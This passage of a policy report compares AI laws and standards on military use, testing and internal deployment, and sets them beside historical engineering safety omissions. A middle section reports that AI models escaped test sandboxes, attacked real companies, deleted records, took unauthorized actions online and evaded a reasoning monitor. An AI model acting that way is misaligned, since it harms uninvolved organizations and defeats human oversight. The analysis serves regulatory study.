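|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded if it is the only purpose | Excluded, apart from testing in real-world conditions | Disputed | Covered for banned and high-risk uses; extra rules for the most capable models concern systemic risks |
| Council of Europe convention | Defense excluded; governments may exempt national security | Excluded, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No separate rule | Covered if they affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
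| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk | Covered for catastrophic risks | Covered for catastrophic risks | Mostly left out |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No exclusion | Covered if the organization includes it | Covered if the organization includes it | Covered |
| NIST framework | No exclusion | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The military exclusions are narrower than they look. A surveillance system that only an army uses falls outside the AI Act, but it comes under the Act if the police start using it, according to the Act's recitals (introductory notes). The convention lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

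SB 53 and the RAISE Act also apply to AI that a developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how recent laws treat such AI. Both state laws require the largest developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every three months.

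The two laws share some weaknesses. A developer must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, as Kwon and Casper point out in their revised paper. Officials receive summaries instead of test data and have no independent way to check them. Only New York requires developers to register, so that officials know whom to supervise, and only California protects whistleblowers.

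SB 53's biggest exclusion is for smaller harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that seriously injured 40 people in each of ten separate incidents would injure 400 people without reaching the threshold. The reporting rules are a little broader, because a developer must tell the state if its loss of control of a model injures even one person.

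ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework have the fewest exclusions, but both are voluntary, which gives governments and companies less reason to fight over their scope. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organization choose the boundaries of its management system, so a developer could obtain a certificate that covers its customer chatbot but not its research department.

### Why drafters limit the scope

Some limits on scope come from the treaties that govern an organization. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member country. The Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute puts national defense outside the organization's work. These limits can explain why both organizations left out military AI without either copying the other or overlooking the subject. The two limits probably have a common origin, since governments wrote both treaties and wanted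 to keep control of their own armed forces.

Standards committees have a different constraint, because ISO and IEC approve standards by consensus. They define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on important issues from any major interest group. A committee may therefore drop a requirement that one such group keeps opposing, and the published text need not mention the omission. The convention also needed broad agreement among the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries. It applies fully to public authorities, but each government can choose how to deal with risks from private companies.

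Legal tradition can also narrow a law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describing the AI Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market or goes into use. Kwon and Casper find the same approach in the laws of the EU, California and New York, and in a proposed US federal law. They argue that all four inherited from product regulation the assumptions that development ends before release begins and that the danger comes from outside use.

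If they are right, legislators can make the same omission because they borrowed a way of thinking, even if they borrowed no text. But the four laws count as fewer than four independent cases, because New York's provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. Both states also regulate internal use explicitly, so their legislators had at least noticed the subject.

Legislators can correct a stated exclusion more easily than a blind spot, because nobody has to discover it first. But if an AI model deletes a company's records during a test, the harm to the company is the same whether the gap in the rules was stated or overlooked.

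An exclusion can also contain a blind spot if drafters deliberately leave out an activity without foreseeing one of its dangers. The exceptions to an exclusion give some idea of what its drafters foresaw. The Council of Europe's drafters recognized that testing could interfere with people's rights, and kept such testing within the convention. The EU's drafters kept "testing in real world conditions" within the AI Act, defining it as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. They had evidently considered deliberate trials on the public, but a model that leaves its simulation by accident does not fit the definition well.

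### What happened in the tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, two models had accessed the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident. According to Soares, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

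The Claude models were taking tests of hacking ability, built by an outside partner, that required each model to attack a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Each was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to its target's and deleted records. Another stopped when it identified the systems as real.

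Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. It changed this view in a fuller assessment published in September, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the task.

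In tests like this, developers also commonly switch off a model's safeguards against hacking to measure its abilities, which makes isolation much more important. Anthropic later found that the hacking safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents that it first disclosed. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught some of the incidents, but not the one that concerned Anthropic most. In that case, the model's faulty reasoning that everything was happening in a simulation overcame its own restraint and also misled the monitor.

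The search for incidents could have a similar weakness. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed some relevant records, including those of a fourth incident. A much larger search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage, so the search could have missed a kind of incident that Claude does not recognize. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which should provide a better check.

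### What the rules required beforehand

If a rule required isolation and a company broke it, the incident is not evidence of an omission. The next table summarizes what each instrument called for before July 2026 and adds the EU's Code of Practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed.

| Instrument | Provisions relevant to isolating tests |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No specific rule; providers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks and protect those models against security threats |
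| Code of Practice | Includes sandboxes (isolated environments) among the defenses against a model copying itself out of the company |
| Council of Europe convention | Encourages governments to enable supervised, controlled environments for testing |
| SB 53 | No specific rule; developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, but not in force until January 2027 |
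| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific rule; organizations must plan their testing and check that suppliers meet their needs |
| NIST framework | No specific rule; calls for ways to shut down systems that do not behave as intended |

Isolation was also an established precaution outside AI. ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard, calls for separate development, testing and live systems. Anthropic had intended to isolate its tests and believes the incidents would not have occurred if it had succeeded. OpenAI did isolate its test environment, but its models broke out. These cases are therefore mainly failures to carry out a known precaution well enough, and only weak evidence that the people who wrote the rules had overlooked it.

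In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model then took unauthorized actions online. An isolation rule would have prevented this only by forbidding that kind of test. Testers who need a live connection also need rules about what a model may do with it.

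The incidents point to some narrower omissions. The AI Act's security provision for advanced models is mostly about protecting the model from outside threats, but in these incidents outsiders needed protection from it. NIST's framework has a provision on protecting people who take part in tests, but none specifically on damage to an uninvolved company's computers. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models that lack hacking safeguards.

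Anthropic also came unusually close to documenting its own blind spot. It said its testing before release "did not anticipate" incidents of this kind. The testing had never included a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added such exercises and thinks other gaps likely remain.

These incidents prove that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. All four of Anthropic's cases involved the same partner's tests, so they are not four independent failures. The companies looked for these cases and disclosed them, so when the cases became known depends partly on when the companies looked. Anthropic's fourth case, for example, had happened in January. The incidents also cannot show whether omissions are correlated across instruments, because that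 would require comparing many dangers, including ones the rules covered well.

Reporting rules show a gap more clearly. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed probably fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, since nobody was reported injured and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The definition of a serious incident quoted by DLA Piper (2025) includes a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, but does not list hacking as such. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

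The Code covers more, because its duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if the company never releases the model. But companies may not comply. Soares writes that the European Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier incident, in May.

### Whether the AI Act covers the tests

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market or into use. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing and that it "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If he is right, the legislators excluded testing on purpose but did not foresee that agents could escape during it.

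An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the rule already exists, because Article 2(8) sets the limit by when an activity takes place and does not mention its effects.

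The Commission has a stronger case if the company was already using the model for ordinary work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, cites a recital that treats a model as already on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into use. On this reading, the Act covers a model that engineers use every day to write code, but not one that has only been used in tests.

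*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's staff already relied on that model for other work, the company would find it harder to argue that everything the model did was testing.

Pistillo considers several objections, including that the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. He argues that this exemption does not cover research aimed at improving a product. The same recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could try to rely on that exemption, but this would be difficult if the model had exposed people's personal data.

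The wording of the Act's testing exclusion is unclear enough that two specialists, Kwon and Casper, changed their interpretation between versions of their paper. They first described the exclusion as in tension with the Act's rules on internal use. In the revised version, they suggest that it may cover only work done before any use, inside or outside the company.

The Commission has another argument for models that a company eventually releases. It told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Under this interpretation, a company that releases a model is answerable for how it handled the earlier tests. Anthropic says that its production models were among those that attacked real systems, so this argument could apply to some of its cases. The hardest case for the Commission would be a model that a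 company used only for tests and never released.

Lawmakers and lawyers have questioned whether the EU should update the Act to cover testing, according to MLex (2026). More general laws may cover part of the gap. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. EU product liability law may be less helpful to victims because, as Gori notes, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will.

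Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). The Commission's AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In its requests to leading developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

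Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that breaches the Act could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information so far and was still assessing the replies.

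## Shared omissions in the safety standards of other fields

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few and too recent to show whether separately written rules tend to fail together. Buildings, cars and power plants have had safety rules for much longer, and earthquakes, crashes and floods have tested some of them. This section covers four cases in which separate groups may have left out the same thing. Steel building frames and crash tests mostly fit that description. In the third case, indoor comfort, experts dispute whether the standards left anything out. In the fourth, flooding at nuclear plants, the worst omission was specific to one country.

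### Welded steel frames in the United States and Japan

The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994, and the Kobe earthquake struck Japan a year later. Both earthquakes cracked steel joints that engineers had expected to hold.

The buildings were welded steel moment frames, in which rigid joints between beams and columns resist sideways shaking. In a severe earthquake the beams should bend permanently near their ends, which absorbs energy without bringing the building down. Because building codes relied on this bending, they allowed frames much weaker than would be needed to prevent it. The approach fails if a joint cracks before the beam bends.

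*Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* (Hamburger and Malley, 2019) describes how engineers in Los Angeles discovered the cracks partly by luck. Workers at the Getty museum, then under construction, noticed strange cracks in exposed joints. At Santa Clarita City Hall, an engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. Inspectors eventually found visible fractures in more than 20 buildings.

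The damage was less severe than people first feared. None of these frames collapsed, and half of those inspected had no joint damage, according to *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, a history Reis and Bonowitz wrote for the US government in 2000. The report also shows how much engineers could have known beforehand.

The American rules overlooked the joint's weakness, and from 1988 the Uniform Building Code required the joint in earthquake-resistant steel frames unless the engineer could prove that another type would work. Engineers also had to design any alternative for 25% more force. These rules presumably discouraged them from trying other joints, some of which might have been better.

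Researchers had been breaking these joints in laboratories for years. The table gives the main results for four sets of tests. Bending is measured in radians, and 0.01 radians is a little over half a degree.

| Tests published | Result | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | Four of five joints with the usual bolted web broke abruptly, though only after bending by at least 0.02 | Performance was excellent overall |
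| 1985 | Six of eight joints failed in a brittle way | The tests confirmed the design |
| 1987–88 | Four of eight typical joints failed to bend by more than 0.01 | Fractures are dangerous, and good welding is important |
| 1993 | Seven of eight joints failed to reach the target of 0.015 | The profession should review its practices |

Researchers mostly blamed the early fractures on bad welding and treated them as exceptions. Reis and Bonowitz think bad welding was common enough to count as a feature of the system. Engineers also applied the test results to much larger beams than anyone had tested. No American test before 1994 used a beam deeper than 24 inches, but many of the Northridge fractures were in beams 30 or 36 inches deep. Later research showed that deeper beams bend less before they break. The 1985 tests were for a 47-story building with 36-inch beams, but used beams 18 inches deep.

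Egor Popov, the leading California researcher on these joints, later said, "I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were." The 1993 paper, by Engelhardt and Husain, came out one month before the earthquake. They had suggested in 1991 that poor welding and inspection might be widespread. A prominent welding expert, whose specialty was different from theirs, replied that this was "wrong and very much out of line", which is a reason not to expect too much from simply adding another profession to a committee.

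Japanese practice was different enough for the comparison to be interesting.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Usual columns | H-shaped | Square tubes |
| Where workers welded the joints | Mostly at the building site | Often in a workshop |
| How they protected the hot weld from air | Material inside the welding wire | A supply of gas |
| Rigid joints | Only in selected places | Throughout the frame |

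Welded joints still turned out to be one of the weakest points of modern steel frames in both the United States and Japan. *Steel Moment Frames for Earthquakes in United States and Japan* (2000) found significant differences in design but "even greater similarities" in the structures and the procedures for designing them, and these similarities may partly explain the shared weakness.

The joints in the two countries failed for partly different reasons, as did some of the programs that failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In many Japanese buildings the beams bent considerably before the joints broke, as they should have, while most American joints broke with almost no bending. Parts of Kobe also shook harder than the Japanese code had assumed, so serious damage was to be expected there even in buildings that followed the code. One Japanese joint, used on heavy box-shaped columns,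 closely resembled the American one, and investigators reported no serious damage to it.

Having two national practices to compare also helped investigators afterwards. American joints had broken mostly at the bottom of the beam, and one suspected cause was the root of the weld, which was on the underside and hard to inspect. In the Japanese joints, the root was on the upper side of the bottom plate, but these joints also broke mostly at the bottom, so the position of the root could not be the whole explanation. Investigators then suspected the concrete floor slab attached to the top of the beam, because some Kobe joints without a slab had broken at both top and bottom.

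A shared professional culture seems the best explanation for why both countries trusted these welded steel frames, as neither account suggests that one country copied its rules from the other. Neither country had seen much earthquake damage to steel buildings before. In the United States, that good record was partly misunderstood. Steel-framed buildings had done well in the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, but they had riveted joints and got most of their sideways strength from masonry walls. Later earthquake reports used "steel frame" for all kinds of steel building, so welded frames got credit for how well other types had performed.

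Technical framing probably also contributed, since engineers' software analyzed beams and columns in detail but not the joints between them. The role of commercial interest is harder to assess. The steel industry sponsored much of the research and helped write the codes, but so did the makers of competing materials.

### Crash tests built around an average man

US car safety regulators have used crash test dummies since the 1970s. Designers based early dummies on a midsize man and scaled that body to represent a small woman and a large man, according to *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety rules.

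American tests did include a small female dummy, but it represents the 5th percentile, so about 95% of women are larger. The tests had no dummy of average female size, and the small one was not built mainly from data on how women's bodies respond in a crash.

The omission extends beyond the United States. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) notes that both regulatory and consumer tests use the average man to represent the average adult. It describes the first published crash tests to use dummies of both an average woman and an average man and compare the results with real injuries. The tests simulated rear impacts at 16 km/h, using seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. In real crashes, both seats had protected men's and women's necks to significantly different degrees. The two dummies also responded noticeably differently, so one dummy's results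 did not reliably predict the other's. Two seats are too few to show how large the problem is across all cars.

Crash statistics give a better idea of the possible harm, and the trend is encouraging. The table gives NHTSA's estimates of how much more likely a woman is to die than a man in a similar crash.

| Model years | Extra risk of death for women |
|---|---|
| 1960–2009 | 18.3% |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% |
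| 2015–2020 | 2.9% |

Most of this improvement came before regulators adopted any of the new female dummies. NHTSA links the improvement to features such as better seat belts and air bags. Protections developed with imperfect dummies can evidently still help people the dummies represent badly.

Women remain more likely to suffer many nonfatal injuries. In a press release about a newer study, NHTSA reports that women's risk of a moderate or worse injury is 46% higher in frontal crashes, and 128% higher for the foot and ankle. The study compared odds, which make a difference look bigger than risks do when an injury is common. Women had a significantly higher risk in 39 of 150 statistical models, far more than the four or so that chance alone would produce if sex made no difference. This comparison is rough because the models overlap.

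These figures don't show how much of the remaining difference is due to the dummies. NHTSA's report to Congress cites a study of fatal crashes in which factors such as age, height, belt use and seat position affected 32% of the women and 18% of the men. Height alone made no significant difference for 86% of the injuries in the newer study. If body size matters so little, a smaller version of a male dummy may not represent women well, though this evidence is indirect.

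American and European crash tests are also less separate than you would expect from the number of organizations, because they can share dummies. One family of dummies is called WorldSID, short for Worldwide Harmonized Side Impact Dummy. A shared dummy has the same effect as borrowed text, since every test that relies on it misses any difference between people that the dummy fails to reproduce. Coverage studies that rely on the MIT list of AI risks have a similar problem. But a better shared dummy can improve many countries' tests at once.

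The technical requirements of testing are another cause. A dummy has to survive repeated crashes and give nearly the same readings in every laboratory, which makes adding a new body type slow and expensive. NHTSA analyzed more than 570 tests to check the consistency of one new female dummy. The original designers knew that women differed from men and thought, or at least hoped, that scaling would be good enough, so the original omission was probably not a blind spot in the strict sense.

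The correction is still incomplete in late 2026. A congressional committee complained in 2021 that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years. The agency's new small female dummy for frontal crashes, THOR-05F, originally broke during rear-seat tests and needed a stronger chest. NHTSA has now published the design, but regulators will not consider the dummy for official use until there is a final rule, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reports that the dummy is not expected in new-car tests until 2027 or 2028. A matching dummy for side impacts is further behind, partly because its pelvic bones did not stay in place.

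Both new dummies represent a small woman, so neither fills the gap for average women. NHTSA has supported a computer model of an average woman and is studying whether it also needs a physical dummy. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European consumers, has revised its 2026 tests to take more account of differences between occupants, as *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains. The revised tests include computer simulation, which can represent a new body type without years of developing a physical dummy.

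### A disputed omission in indoor comfort standards

Engineers widely use two standards to determine what indoor temperatures people find comfortable. ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes Standard 55, and ISO publishes ISO 7730. Neither is mainly about safety, but the dispute over them shows how easily a reader can mistake part of a standard for an omission.

In 2015, Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt argued in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand* that indoor climate rules used the metabolic rate of an average man and might overestimate women's by up to 35%. A person with a lower metabolic rate produces less heat and, other things being equal, prefers a warmer room.

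Kingma measured 16 young women doing light office work. They produced an average of 48 watts of heat per square meter of skin, compared with a standard value of 58 for a 40-year-old man weighing 70 kilograms, according to Science News' *Building standards aren’t to blame for chilly offices*. The standard value was about 21% too high for these women. Many news stories concluded that offices were cold because the rules were written for men.

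Defenders of the standards answered that the recommended temperatures came from asking people how they felt. Olesen, a former chair of the committee for Standard 55, pointed to the original experiments, which included equal numbers of men and women in the same clothing.

| Experiment | Men | Women | Temperature men preferred | Temperature women preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments, 1960s | 488 | 488 | 25.4°C | 25.8°C |
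| Follow-up, 1975 | 32 | 32 | 25.0°C | 25.1°C |

The differences are tiny. Women produced less heat in these experiments but also lost less through evaporation. Olesen also objected that Kingma had tested no men under the same conditions. Olesen, a former chair, had a reason to defend the standard, but Gail Brager, a building scientist at Berkeley, agreed that the study did not explain why women were cold at work.

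Thermostat settings are a more likely cause. A study of 100 office buildings found an average summer temperature of 22.9°C, which was below both the winter average of 23.4°C and what the standards recommend. Overcooling affects women more because they often wear lighter clothes in summer, while some men keep their suits on.

However, Olesen's own article cites a review in which women were more likely than men to be dissatisfied in the same conditions, by a ratio of 1.74, and were especially sensitive to cold. A standard could therefore have the right average temperature for both sexes but permit a range that suits women less well. Kingma's point about energy is also still partly right. In an office with equal numbers of men and women, using 58 watts instead of an average of 53 would overestimate body heat by about 9%, so engineers might install more cooling than they need.

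Olesen said that the disputed method in Standard 55 came from ISO 7730, according to Building Design+Construction's *Difference in male-female thermal comfort is due to clothing, ASHRAE says*. Both standards rest on the same experiments, so they should count as one attempt to work out what people find comfortable. If the experiments had included only men, both standards would have had the same defect, and an engineer who compared them would have been reassured by their agreement.

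Someone who read only the formula would see a male metabolic rate and might mark women as missing, even though half of the volunteers in the research behind it were women. Coverage studies of AI standards could make the same mistake, because they normally score the published text and not the evidence the committee used.

### Flood protection at nuclear plants

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and caused the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. *Fukushima Could Have Been Prevented* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) argues that the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator could have avoided the accident by following international standards and best practice. If so, the accident is not an example of a danger that the whole nuclear industry had failed to imagine.

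Other countries had already responded to related dangers. PreventionWeb's *Why Fukushima was preventable*, a summary of Acton and Hibbs's longer report, says that European countries greatly improved their plants' defenses after a flood at a French plant in 1999. The United States took similar action after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, but Japan had not prepared adequately for a plant to lose its power supply.

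Later researchers reached a similar conclusion. International Business Times' *Fukushima disaster should never have happened* quotes them as saying that Japanese experts paid too little attention to evidence of earlier large tsunamis, and that the calculation of the largest likely tsunami at the plant seemed to contain basic mistakes. They also found that neighboring nuclear plants had been designed for different conditions, for no apparent reason. Anyone who had compared them could have asked why one site needed less protection than another.

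Fukushima is therefore poor evidence for a shared omission. Some countries, drawing on different experiences, had found and corrected a weakness that Japan had not, which shows what separate development can achieve. The United States acted because of terrorism, but a safeguard that keeps a plant safe when its normal systems fail can also help in a flood.

But French and American improvements did not protect people living near Fukushima. Good coverage in one country helps people elsewhere only if their own country copies it, and Japan largely did not.

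Both verdicts came after the disaster, when it was obvious which danger had mattered most. Before 2011, Japanese officials also had to consider earthquakes, equipment failures and operator mistakes. This makes the omission easier to understand, although the French flood had given them a specific reason to look at flooding.

### How people discovered the problems

None of these accounts describes the responsible committee finding and correcting the problem in a routine review before an accident or outside criticism.

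| Case | Early evidence | What led people to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel frames | Laboratory fractures from 1969 | The 1994 and 1995 earthquakes | Both countries changed their rules |
| Crash dummies | Higher death and injury rates among women | Research and pressure from Congress | New dummies exist, but the US has not adopted them |
| Indoor comfort | Measurements of women's metabolic rate | Outside research | Defenders rejected most of the criticism |
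| Nuclear flooding | The 1999 French flood and evidence of past tsunamis | In Europe, the 1999 flood | Europe improved its plants, while Japan did too little before 2011 |

In both the steel and nuclear cases, someone had seen evidence of the danger at least a decade before the disaster, but the people in charge of the rules did not treat it as urgent. In the terms used for AI standards, these were omissions that some experts knew about. If that is typical, adding more groups to look for dangers will help less than one might expect, because the difficulty is often getting people to take a warning seriously.

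Even after a recent disaster in another country, experts may keep a shared assumption by doubting the data. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported a claim by a speaker named Yashinsky that Japanese experts had visited Los Angeles after the Northridge earthquake and decided that its highest shaking measurements must be wrong. Yashinsky said that if they had believed the measurements, they would have realized that the safety margins for Japanese bridges were far too small. When an earthquake struck Kobe a year after Northridge, many bridges there collapsed or were seriously damaged. This is one person's account, and it concerns bridges rather than buildings.

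Deliberate review worked much better once engineers knew what to look for. After Northridge, inspectors went back to buildings that had been through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco and found broken joints that had gone unnoticed for about five years. A $12 million research program then investigated the causes. The code dropped its standard joint and required engineers to show by testing that a design would work. The students in Kantorowitz's experiments similarly found few omissions when nobody had told them to look for any.

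How people find a gap also depends on the available data. Road crashes are common and governments record them, so NHTSA could measure a difference in death rates of only a few percent. Severe earthquakes are rare, and ceilings and fireproofing hide the joints, so cracks from earlier earthquakes went largely unnoticed. AI incidents currently resemble earthquake damage more than car crashes, because the public often depends on companies to find and disclose them.

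### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People remember these cases because something went wrong or a newspaper reported that it had, so the cases can show that shared omissions happen and how, but not how often.

Studying only famous failures could make shared omissions seem far more common than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries share a serious omission on 2% of safety topics. A topic with a shared omission has a 50% chance of producing a famous failure, and any other topic has a 1% chance. Out of 10,000 topics, 200 have a shared omission and produce 100 famous failures, while the other 9,800 produce 98. A historian who studied only the famous failures would find a shared omission in about half of them, which is about 25 times the true rate.

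Famous cases can also understate the number of shared omissions, because an omission that nothing has tested yet leaves no famous case. If the Los Angeles and Kobe earthquakes had struck thirty years later, engineers might have continued to regard the old joints as excellent until then. The history of disasters therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of shared omissions.

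The earthquake surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Architectural Institute of Japan's *Reconnaissance Report on Damage to Steel Building Structures* (1995) covers 988 steel buildings, of which 90 had collapsed and another 332 had severe damage. Every building in the count had at least minor damage, so the 9% collapse rate does not apply to all steel buildings in Kobe. The survey also left out old buildings with light steel parts, many of which had collapsed. A builder who checked 2,396 joints in several damaged modern buildings found damage in only 3.3% of the joints. The two sets of figures are compatible, but a writer could make steel frames look either terrible or quite safe by citing only one of them.

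A fair estimate of how often separately written standards share an omission would require choosing a set of them before anyone knew how well they had worked. Researchers could then count how many shared an omission, how many differed, and how many covered the danger well. Successful standards are hard to study because the dangers they properly control rarely make the news.

Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Reis and Bonowitz reviewed thirty years of tests at once, already knowing that the joints would break, and they acknowledge that the pattern may not have been apparent from any single study. A fair history would also count the warnings that turned out to be wrong. The comfort dispute is at least a partial example, since a committee that raised its recommended temperatures because of 16 women's metabolic rates would probably have been acting on a misunderstanding.

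Even a fair sample of engineering disasters would be a poor guide to some of the omissions that matter for AI. An inspector can find a cracked joint, and a hospital records an injured driver. But if AI gradually concentrates power or weakens people's ability to think for themselves, there may be no single event that prompts anyone to check what the standards left out.

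## Ways to reduce shared omissions, and the case for common standards

Experts had warning signs before both the Northridge earthquake and the Fukushima nuclear accident, so adding more experts is not always enough. A remedy for shared omissions needs to get people to look in different places, or make it harder for them to ignore what someone has already found.

### Requiring different methods

*Forced diversity* means requiring separate groups to use different methods, instead of only keeping them apart. The danger is that one of the methods turns out to be bad. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues at City University London studied this danger for pairs of computer programs in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (2014). They found that forcing diversity is surprisingly safe when nobody knows which method is worse.

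Their result also works for standards. Call a standard deficient if it omits more than some acceptable number of hazards. Suppose that method A produces a deficient standard 5% of the time and method B does so 50% of the time, and that developers must follow two standards. In the worst case, the pair is deficient whenever both standards are. With one standard from each method, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If each group instead chooses its own method, and picks A with probability α, the chance is

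(0.05α + 0.5(1 − α))²

This comes to 7.6% if the groups are equally likely to pick either method, and 3.4% if they pick the better one 70% of the time. Free choice does better only if they pick the better one more than about 76% of the time. In general, the break-even point is 1/(1 + √k), where k is the better method's failure rate divided by the worse method's, here 0.1.

Forced diversity is mainly meant to make the two standards omit different hazards, so that each covers the other's gaps. The calculation assumes that this fails completely, which makes the result more impressive. But if everyone already knows that method A is better, using it twice cuts the worst-case risk to 0.25%. The result also depends on developers having to follow both standards. If half the developers follow each standard, half use the worse method.

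Popov and colleagues give a small real example, using C and Pascal programs that solved the same mathematical problem. Among pairs with one program in each language, 1.6% shared a failure, compared with 2.3% of pairs chosen without regard to language.

Committees could apply forced diversity by giving two groups different starting texts. One might start from an ISO standard and the other from reports of AI incidents, so that a gap in the ISO text would not reach both drafts. The groups could also look for hazards differently, with one working backwards from possible harms and the other asking what happens when each part of a system fails. Or committees could recruit one group from other professions, such as nursing or labor law. The evidence is best for different search methods, which helped in the experiments on railway software and requirements documents. The value of adding other professions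 is untested.

Developing two standards would cause considerable delay, since a law that relies on both has to wait for both, and the European committees missed their deadlines with one. No AI standards body appears to have adopted forced diversity as a policy. The nearest case is EN 18286, which departed from the ISO concept of risk to satisfy the AI Act, after a delay of more than a year.

### Searching for risks that nobody has listed

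Most company safety frameworks lack a serious commitment to finding unknown risks, and the tests available to developers have a similar gap. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardized tests of whether a model behaves dangerously. It sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it.

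| Kind of risk | What it includes | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Recognized risks with established tests, such as biased answers | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Behavior that researchers expect but do not yet understand well | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behavior that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to say which risks they leave out, as the designers of 72 of the 210 benchmarks do. Readers could then see some omissions that now go unstated. They also recommend more open-ended testing. Software can keep rewriting prompts until one produces a new kind of failure, testers can observe what emerges when several models interact, and outsiders can submit attacks through a public portal.

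Their third recommendation is to treat known problems in machine learning as safety problems. For example, researchers have long known that models perform worse on data unlike their training data, but few safety benchmarks test for it. This recommendation probably takes the least work of the three because the evidence already exists. It would also have helped most with the steel frames, whose weakness was visible in published research.

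There is some evidence that open-ended tests can find neglected risks. LLMArena, one of the two benchmarks in the last row, had several models interact and exposed herding, in which models copy each other. US federal documents almost never mention multi-agent risks such as this.

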